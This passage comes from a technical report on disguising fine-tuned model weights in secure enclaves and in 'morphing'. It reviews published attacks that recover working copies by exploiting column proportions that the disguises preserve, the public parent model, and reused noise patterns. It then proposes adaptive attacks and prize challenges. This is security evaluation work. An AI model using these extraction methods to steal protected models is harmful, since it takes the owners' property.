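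According to Zhou and colleagues, Ziqi Zhang and others attacked schemes built on additive masks in 2024. The following year, in *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues broke five schemes based on shuffling and rescaling, including TransLinkGuard and TSQP. They assumed that a company had fine-tuned a public model for a particular task. They also assumed that the thief knew the public model, could inspect the disguised weights, and had at most 1% as much labelled data as the company had used.

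The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights and had learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A thief who ignored the disguised weights and fine-tuned the public model got a copy that was right 67.0% of the time. Using the disguised weights raised that to between 94.7% and 95.2%, depending on the scheme, compared with 95.0% for a thief who had the undisguised weights. Tests on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and the image model ViT-Base gave similar results, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

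All five schemes had looked secure under an easier test. Earlier researchers had often fine-tuned the disguised weights directly and taken a useless model as evidence that the disguise worked. When Wang and colleagues repeated this test, the copies were on average only 62% to 68% as accurate as those of a thief who ignored the disguised weights and started from the public model. Yet the disguised weights contained nearly everything a better attack needed.

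The retraining experiment on Llama 3.2 1B is a test of the same kind. It trains damaged weights in the ordinary way and measures how much training is needed to repair them. If they need a lot, that shows ordinary training repairs the damage slowly, but not how much information the damaged weights still contain.

### Two more disguises, and a mathematical argument

Wang and colleagues also designed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which shuffles and rescales the columns and adds a mask. Against ArrowCloak, their own attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 87.2% for the best of the older schemes. Another scheme from 2025, LoRO, uses a low-rank mask built from two thin matrices.

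In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak, LoRO and TSQP, which had already been broken once. They tested the schemes' weight disguises on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies over ten combinations of model and task. A thief with the undisguised weights would have averaged 91.1%, and one who ignored the disguised weights would have averaged 62.5%.

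| Scheme | Disguise | What stayed intact | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a tiny fraction of the weights | Nearly all the weights | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles the columns | Every column | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Rescales the columns | The proportions within each column | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | Everything outside a few dimensions | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Shuffles, rescales and adds a low-rank mask | The proportions within each column, outside a few dimensions | 90.3% |
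| All four types of disguise combined | | The same, for nearly all the weights | 90.0% |

Each of these failures occurred because some structure of the weights survived. Doubling a column with the weights 3 and 4 gives 6 and 8, which are still in the proportion 3 to 4. Moving the column doesn't change the proportion either. This helps an attacker who has the public parent model, because fine-tuning changes the proportions very little. Wang and colleagues measured the difference on a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no relation. The private columns differed from their public originals by an average of 0.0006, while the next most similar public column was 0.80 away.

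Combining the disguises did not help much, because they all left a large part of this structure in place. Schemes such as ArrowCloak can also change the disguise from time to time by drawing new random numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that more frequent changes can weaken the protection, because they give the thief several disguises of the same weights to compare.

The ArrowCloak results show how much a conclusion can depend on who designs the attack. The table gives the accuracy of the copies for the four model and task combinations that both groups tested.

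| Model and task | ArrowCloak's designers (2025) | Zhou and colleagues (2026) | Thief with undisguised weights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, whether one sentence follows from another | 57.0% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| BERT-Base, whether a passage answers a question | 63.4% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Base, whether a film review is favourable | 73.5% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| ViT-Base, sorting pictures into 100 categories | 55.2% | 89.8% | 90.4% |

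Besides citing failed attacks, Wang and colleagues argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem that underlies several modern encryption methods. The problem is to find the unknowns in a large system of linear equations that contgain small random errors. They wrote the public weights as the disguised weights times an unknown matrix, plus the small changes made by fine-tuning. Those changes served as the errors, and statistical tests suggested that they were large enough and followed a bell curve.

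Writing ArrowCloak as a case of learning with errors does not prove that it is secure. It shows that anyone who could solve every learning-with-errors problem could break ArrowCloak. A security proof has to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could solve problems of this type that are known to be hard. A special case of a hard problem can be easy. For example, no general method can solve every equation in whole numbers, but 3x = 12 is easy to solve.

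ArrowCloak's equations were also a special case. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the unknown matrix has 589,824 entries, but in ArrowCloak 2,304 numbers and the order of the columns determine all of them. A thief didn't need the exact solution either, because weights close to the originals are enough for a working copy.

Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes columns with one another, so that the original proportions no longer appear. Their attack on it produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as copies made without using the disguised weights. But with the smaller Qwen model, the copy classified 66.9% of film reviews correctly, compared with 51.2% for a copy made without them. Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim general security for the new disguise. They tested it only with the attack they had built for the older schemes and leave attacks designed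 for the new one to later work.

### How closely morphing resembles these schemes

The most important difference is that the attackers in these experiments all had the target's public parent model. A network that trains a model from scratch gives them nothing comparable, and Wang and colleagues say the older disguises may be adequate in that case. This advantage doesn't extend to a network that morphs a fine-tuned public model.

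Even without a public parent, a weak disguise can fail completely. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, simulated a version of TransLinkGuard in which the enclave also hides some activations with random noise. On their hardware, generating fresh noise for every calculation increased the wait for the first token of an answer from 3.6 seconds to 187. The faster version mixes ten stored noise patterns in new proportions each time. Saini and colleagues exploited the reuse of these patterns to recover an exact copy of Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 82.34% of a set of arithmetic word problems, the same share as the original.

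The attack recovered the secret ordering of one layer in about six minutes. Storing more noise patterns only lengthened the attack in proportion, unlike adding bits to an encryption key. SLIP-SEC, the protocol with one trusted server, avoids this particular flaw by using each mask only once. Morphing also avoids it if the nodes draw each rotation independently.

Morphing also disguises the weights much more thoroughly than the enclave schemes did. A random rotation of 2,048 dimensions mixes all of them together, so it does not preserve the proportions in individual columns. Morphing can use such a rotation because the neighbouring stage absorbs the opposite rotation into its own weights, which leaves nothing to undo while the model runs. The enclave schemes used simple disguises because a slow processor had to remove them from every result. Zhou and colleagues' latest experiment also suggests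 that mixing matters, since even mixing columns in pairs stopped their existing attack.

But a rotation also leaves some structure intact, namely the lengths of the columns it acts on and the angles between them. The thief has less to do than in the enclave schemes, where someone with disguised weights from a customer's device has to recover something close to the true weights before the model will work. A morphed stage already works, so a thief with a full set needs only the rotations that connect each stage to the next. Long and colleagues did not test whether the surviving lengths and angles would help to find those rotations.

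Changing the disguise often has different effects in the two cases. A second copy of a finished, morphed stage reveals the rotation between the two copies, but nothing more about the original weights.

The record of attacks on enclave schemes is also selective, because papers about attacks tend to focus on schemes that the attacks can break. Wang and colleagues left out GroupCover, a scheme that mixes groups of columns, because it requires too much computation inside the enclave. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a public parent model could help a thief guess the groups, but they report no attack on GroupCover.

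Designers' tests of their own disguises have been poor predictors of how well the disguises would stand up to other people's attacks. Morphing's designers measured the 0.6 themselves, using a type of attack that had already made five weak schemes look secure. This record doesn't show that morphing will fail, but it is reasonable to treat the figure as provisional until others have tried to lower it.

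### What stronger evidence would look like

The most useful next step would be adaptive attacks, which start from full knowledge of a defence and exploit its particular weaknesses. People other than the defence's designers should carry them out, with an incentive to succeed. For morphing, attackers could search for the missing rotations without retraining everything, and use whatever a participant would have seen. They should also vary the number of blocks in each stage, since a ratio measured with a mismatch after every block may not apply to a network with six boundaries.

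Such tests need not be expensive. Training Llama 3.2 1B on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At the processor speed and rental price assumed earlier for Pluralis-8B, this would take roughly 100 hours and cost about $260. A research group could make a hundred full-length attempts for about $26,000.

A public challenge could attract more attackers. A company could train a model from scratch, publish a complete set of mismatched stages, keep the matching set private, and offer a prize for a working copy made within a stated computing budget. The published material would have to include what real participants see, such as activations and some of the rotations, or the challenge would test a weaker attacker than the network will face. The prize should also reflect the value of the models the company hopes to protect.

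An unclaimed prize would still be a record of failed attacks, and how much it proved would depend on who had tried and for how long. Years of expert review can miss a weakness that an AI model finds in days, as happened with HAWK. A challenge open for a few months would therefore prove little, especially if nobody had attacked it with the best available AI models.

Another uncertainty is whether the ratio rises or falls with model size. Pluralis-8B took about 170 times as much computing to train as the comparison model in the Llama experiment, and the models that Long and colleagues ultimately have in mind would take far more. Tests on models smaller than those would still be useful, because measuring the ratio with the same attack at, say, 0.1, 1 and 10 billion weights would show the trend. It would also help to train some of the models well beyond 20 tokens per weight, since a company that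 wants to sell access would probably do so.

The best support would be a reduction to a problem that cryptographers have studied for years, proving that anyone who could join mismatched stages with little computing could also solve that problem. ArrowCloak shows that the proof would have to run in that direction and apply to the weights that training produces. The second requirement is difficult to meet because cryptographers choose their random numbers from known distributions, while the weights in a trained model depend on the data and on one another in ways nobody can fully describe. To support an excludability ratio, the proof would also have to distinguish an attack that takes 60% of the original computing from one that takes 6%.
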